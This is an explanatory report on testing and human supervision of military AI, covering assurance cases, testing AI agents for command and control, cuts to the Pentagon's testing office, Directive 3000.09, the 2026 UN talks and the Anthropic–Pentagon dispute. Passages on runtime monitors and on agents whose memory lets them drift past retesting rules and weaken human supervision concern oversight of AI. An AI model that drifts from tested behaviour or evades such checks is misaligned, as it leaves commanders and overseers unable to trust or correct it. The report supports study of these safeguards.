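A safety case, which the Pentagon calls an assurance case, brings the test results together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The claim might be that a drone's software mislabels at most 2% of civilian trucks as military over open farmland, in summer daylight, from 100 to 300 metres up. The evidence might be ten errors in 1,000 test images. The argument would explain why the trucks and fields in those images resemble the ones the drone will encounter. If it snows, the argument no longer holds because the fields no longer look like those in the images, even though the test results are still correct.

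Richard and colleagues propose that militaries write down the conditions under which evidence is no longer valid and make someone responsible for acting when they occur. For the drone, these could include snow, a new camera, a new kind of camouflage, or the passing of three months. The same practice would have been appropriate for the outdated target record at Minab.

The autonomy guidebook also recommends safety cases. It suggests certifying a system for a few tasks at first and adding more as evidence accumulates. It acknowledges that large safety cases become hard to manage and that there is no easy way to calculate overall confidence in one. A validated runtime monitor can reduce the evidence needed about the rest of the system, but the monitor then needs its own safety case.

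### Testing AI agents for command and control

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and may remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised that it would undergo "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether current methods could test agents that rigorously. They identified eight assumptions behind those methods and concluded that all eight hold less well for agents.

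Testers normally decide what information a system receives, but an AI agent chooses some of its own sources, so two runs of the same test may use different information. Errors also become more likely as tasks get longer. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a 50-step task has only about a 61% chance of containing no error. An agent with memory may also behave differently after a month in service even though nobody has updated it, so a rule that requires retesting after each software update would not trigger a new test.

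Testers also have difficulty deciding which cases are similar enough that testing one covers the others. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would change support areas. The other is screening the main attack, and moving it would expose the attacking force an hour before it advances. A tester who treated both moves as ordinary reassignments and tested only one could miss the dangerous one.

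Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support broad claims that an agent system is reliable, but that narrower claims may be possible as the methods mature. Testers could define a limited mission, enforce limits on the agent's actions, judge its whole sequence of steps, and measure how much its results vary between runs. Richard and colleagues reasoned from public documents and ran no experiments on agents, and militaries may have better unpublished methods. They also think agents make human supervision harder, but they did not assess ways to test that supervision, which leaves out much of what a commander would want to know.

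### Speed and the 2025 cuts

Delaying a weapon for testing can lead to deaths that the weapon would have prevented. Suppose a new air-defence weapon would save ten lives a month, and testers want three more months to look for a serious fault that they think has a 20% chance of existing. The delay would lead to 30 deaths. Even if the tests were certain to find the fault, the delay would save lives overall only if the fault would otherwise kill more than 150 people (30 / 0.2). Shooting down one airliner could kill more than that, but many faults would not. This is a reason to field some weapons early, especially with limits on where and how troops may use them.

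In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that redundant and non-essential work there was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff reduction from 94 to 46, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported promised savings of $300 million a year. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80%.

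GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found a year later that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The report does not show that any particular weapon entered service with a fault because of the cuts. But Directive 3000.09 gives the office's director a large role in deciding which changes to an autonomous weapon need further operational testing. Frequent software updates will require more of these decisions, and the office has half as many staff as before.

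More testing and a larger testing office would not help much if the Pentagon ignored the results. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and the developers never fully corrected the problem.

Testers can also save time without collecting less evidence. CNAS recommends adapting test-range safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is aboard. This could speed up flight tests considerably, but it would do little to shorten trials of crews on long watches, because the watches themselves have to be long.

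## What do the rules on human supervision require, and can supervisors meet them?

The main rules on autonomous weapons require human judgement, testing and trained operators. None sets a minimum time for an operator to check a target or a minimum share of the machine's errors that a crew must catch.

### The American directive

The most detailed of these rules is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 update and co-wrote the aircraft-identification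 experiments described earlier.

The practical requirements are stricter than that wording suggests. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its displays must show the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's responsibility. The armed services must certify their operators' training and periodically review whether crews understand the weapon's limits, including under enemy interference.

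Three senior officials must also approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, so the directive treats distribution shift as a reason to reconsider a weapon. But an enemy can change its camouflage in a week, and a new review happens only if someone notices the difference and judges it substantial.

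Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, but not from the testing and training. The largest exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods, as long as the targets are materiel (equipment rather than people). Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this description. The exemption makes sense, because a ship without an automatic defence may have no defence against such attacks. But it also means that senior officials need not review the kind of system that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft in 1988, 2003 and 2024.

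A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if people can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Taken literally, this condition is hard for air defence systems to meet, because a single wrong shot can destroy an airliner.

Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are also exempt from the review. A Harpy would not qualify for this exemption because its operators choose a type of radar, and under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group". The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon, which probably excludes most target-recommendation systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

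The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Outsiders can't tell how often the review is waived or how strict it is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had been reviewed.

The directive may soon change. CSIS reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a yearly review after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

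The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. The mission statement quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human supervision. No announced change to the directive is linked to the command. The career fields in robotics planned in the memo could still help supervisors, because they might keep operators in the same kind of job long enough to become experts. Hawley found that routine postings prevented this in Patriot units.

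### Other national commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that more than 50 countries have endorsed, isn't legally binding but covers military AI more broadly than the directive does. Under the declaration, states should test AI systems for well-defined uses throughout their service lives. They should also train the people who use these systems or approve their use, to help them understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Because the declaration covers AI that isn't a weapon, its training commitment applies to analysts who review lists of recommended targets.

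The British Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore comply if its users had limited its mission well enough.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

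Judgement can come well before an attack. A commander who chooses a Harpy's search area and target type after checking for civilian radars exercises judgement, even though nobody can stop the Harpy once it dives. Control, by contrast, suggests that a person can still affect the outcome. The crew of a tank with an active protection system have some control because they can switch the system off, but they make no judgement about any particular rocket.

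The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which CNAS (2023) calls a centrepiece of the American position in UN discussions. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have such control, and that understanding how a weapon functions is a key part of that control.

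The best argument for the American phrase is that a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different kinds of supervision. A single strict standard could make the gun useless or leave the drone with too little oversight. The phrase is weak because a military can call almost any arrangement "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording ambiguous when it updated the directive.

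The word "meaningful" at least rules out a person who presses a button without understanding why. But it provides no test for distinguishing real control from token control, so a military could stretch this phrase too. Either standard would constrain a military more if it included a measurement, such as the share of errors that ordinary crews catch under jamming.

Hawley made a similar complaint about a third phrase, "positive human control", which he says can mean only that a person is sitting at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A soldier at the console may satisfy the wording of a rule without reducing the chance of a wrong shot.

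### What diplomats agreed in 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), combines the two rival phrases into "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

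The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should restrict what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon shouldn't be able to significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use. States should also make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

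Under the draft, states should train operators and "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It doesn't explain how to do this or how to measure success. It also leaves out algorithm aversion, which is undue distrust of automated advice, so a state could follow the draft by making its crews distrust everything the machine recommends.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. By then the wording had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Türkiye read the wording more narrowly, and its delegate states in another United Nations transcript that it creates no new legal standard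 and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. States that agreed on the phrase could evidently still disagree about what a crew has to do.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to them. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the conference gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

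A UN official quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". It changes nothing yet for a crew on watch, because the existing law of war still applies and the draft's advice on training and automation bias is not binding.

### Sixty seconds to check a target

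Suppose a ship's radar detects a possible missile 60 seconds before impact. The software takes six seconds to track and label it, and the operator takes four more to notice and read the alert. Once the operator approves a shot, the interceptor takes four seconds to leave the launcher and 15 to reach the missile, which it must hit at least five seconds before the missile would reach the ship. That leaves the operator at most 26 seconds to decide whether to fire. These figures are invented, and real flight times depend on distance.

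| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The radar detects the object |
| 6 | The software labels it a missile |
| 10 | The operator has read the alert |
| 12 | Last moment to approve a shot and still have time for a second one |
| 36 | Last moment to approve a single shot |
| 55 | Last moment for the interceptor to hit |
| 60 | Impact |

If one shot is enough, the operator has 26 seconds to check the object. If the crew wants time to see whether the first interceptor hit, which takes five seconds, and then fire a second, the operator has only two seconds to check. In that time the operator could perhaps glance at the object's speed, but couldn't ask another ship about the object. If five objects appear at once and one operator has to check them all, even 26 seconds allows only about five seconds for each.

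With the operator on the loop, the machine could launch ten seconds after detection, just as the operator finishes reading the alert. The crew could then stop the attack only by destroying the interceptor in flight. A designer could make the machine wait until the 36-second deadline, which would give the operator the same 26 seconds but leave no time for a second shot.

That second shot is valuable. If each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of hitting, one shot lets 20% of real missiles through and two let through 4%. Now suppose that the object is equally likely to be a missile that would kill 20 people or a friendly jet with two people aboard, and that 24 extra seconds of checking would catch 80% of mistaken identifications without ever stopping a correct shot. The wait costs an average of 1.6 lives from missiles that get through:

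0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) × 20 = 1.6

It saves 0.8 lives aboard friendly jets, because the chance of destroying a jet falls from 96% to 16%:

0.5 × (0.96 − 0.16) × 2 = 0.8

By this count, the crew should fire early. But if the friendly aircraft could be an airliner with 200 people aboard, waiting saves 80 lives and loses the same 1.6. A rule that gave every operator the same number of seconds would be wrong in one of these cases, which is a problem for ARI's proposed legal minimum on decision time. A minimum that depended on local air traffic would be more sensible, though harder to write.

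Time also doesn't help an operator who has nothing to check, doesn't know what to look for or isn't allowed to hold fire. The American directive and the UN draft address all of these problems to some extent.

| What a supervisor needs | What the rules ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A way to step in before unacceptable damage, or to deactivate the weapon in time | How long a check must take |
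| Independent information | Understandable displays; feedback on the system's status in the US directive | Whether a second source must confirm the target |
| Skill | Training in the system's capabilities and limits | How many errors a crew must catch |
| Authority | A responsible chain of command and a way to switch the system off | What happens to an operator who holds fire and is wrong |

A display can meet these requirements and still show the machine's mistake. The Tornado's crew died after a Patriot crew saw a clear but wrong label on the screen and had almost no other source to check it against. Feedback on the system's status would have been more useful aboard the Gettysburg, if it had warned the new watch that IFF was unreliable.

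Authority matters most when the operator disagrees with both the machine and a superior. In 2003, one Patriot battery held fire despite orders to launch, which spared an American jet. Officers are less likely to hold fire if they expect to be punished for failing to stop an incoming missile but not for a mistaken shot that the computer recommended.

### How much to leave to the machine

One option is to require a person to approve each attack, so that the weapon does not fire if the crew is confused or cut off. Someone must also judge beforehand that a particular target is worth attacking, rather than learn afterwards which target the weapon selected. The case for approval is very strong for a planned strike on a building, where waiting an hour usually does little harm.

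Approval doesn't guarantee a real check, though. People approved both the shot at the Tornado and the strike on the school in Minab. In a large missile raid, a crew that has to approve every shot may run out of time while it still has interceptors left. And if jamming cuts a drone's radio link, a strict approval rule makes the drone useless. Supporters of the rule can answer that losing a drone is better than killing the wrong people, which is persuasive when the drone would be attacking a village but less so when it would be defending a hospital.

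Scharre's analysis of operational risk suggests instead limiting how much damage a weapon can do before a person can correct it. People would supervise the weapon, and limits on its area, duration, targets and number of shots would contain its mistakes. The UN draft calls for the same limits.

Suppose a unit has 20 loitering munitions whose software mistakes a local type of tractor for a rocket launcher. If the unit launches all 20 at once over an area with no real launchers, it could destroy 20 tractors, because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake. If it launches four at a time and checks what they hit before sending more, it should destroy no more than four tractors. But with half an hour between batches, the last would leave two hours after the first, and a real launcher might have moved away by then.

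These limits don't prevent the first mistake, and they depend on people who can set them well. An area that was empty at launch may contain a school bus an hour later. A cap on the number of shots is also dangerous in missile defence. If a ship's system must stop after two shots and wait for permission, an enemy can exploit this by sending more than two missiles. A low cap therefore suits attack drones better than a ship's last defence, where limits on direction, speed and time are more useful.

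Others would allow more autonomy wherever people do worse than machines. A tired operator with two seconds to decide may add delay without catching many errors, and may also reject correct warnings. Even Hawley accepts more autonomy for defending against mass ballistic missile attacks, and Wood's example of the armed drone in the headquarters makes a similar case for offensive use.

It is hard to show that people would do worse than machines in the conditions of the next battle. A machine could do better on average in trials because most of them were easy, while a person might be better at recognising a new decoy or a change in civilian traffic. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so removing them can be hard to reverse. The argument for more autonomy is therefore strongest for narrow tasks such as intercepting ballistic missiles, which fly very differently from any airliner,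 and weakest in crowded places, where the meaning of an object can change overnight.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier could exclude its software from some of these uses. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk.

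Anthropic's public objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run them, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might prove important for national defence. The Pentagon mainly objected to a company dictating its operational decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no wish to build fully autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had already ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use".

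Both sides could be right about their main point, because software can be unfit for a lawful use. Directive 3000.09 permits a fully autonomous weapon if it passes the required reviews and tests. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore leaves the Pentagon to judge whether the software is reliable.

There are good reasons for the military to make that judgement. It knows the mission and answers to elected leaders, while a company answers to its owners. A weapon is also less reliable if a company can withdraw its software during a war. A general ban would treat a drone that hunts people in a city the same as one that intercepts missiles over an empty sea. The important measure in both cases is how often the software fails at the particular task, which can't be determined from the claim that frontier models are unreliable or the claim that the use is lawful.

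A supplier may know things about its software that the military doesn't. Patriot's programmers understood the clock error that led to the deaths at Dhahran, but the soldiers using the system did not. A supplier's objection to a use therefore gives the military information, even if the military has the right to decide. The Pentagon would have a stronger claim to make the final decision if it disclosed more about its weapon reviews and had not halved the staff of its operational testing office.

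A contractual ban has limited effect. If the Pentagon replaces Anthropic's model with an equally unreliable one from a company that accepts any lawful use, the weapon will be no safer.
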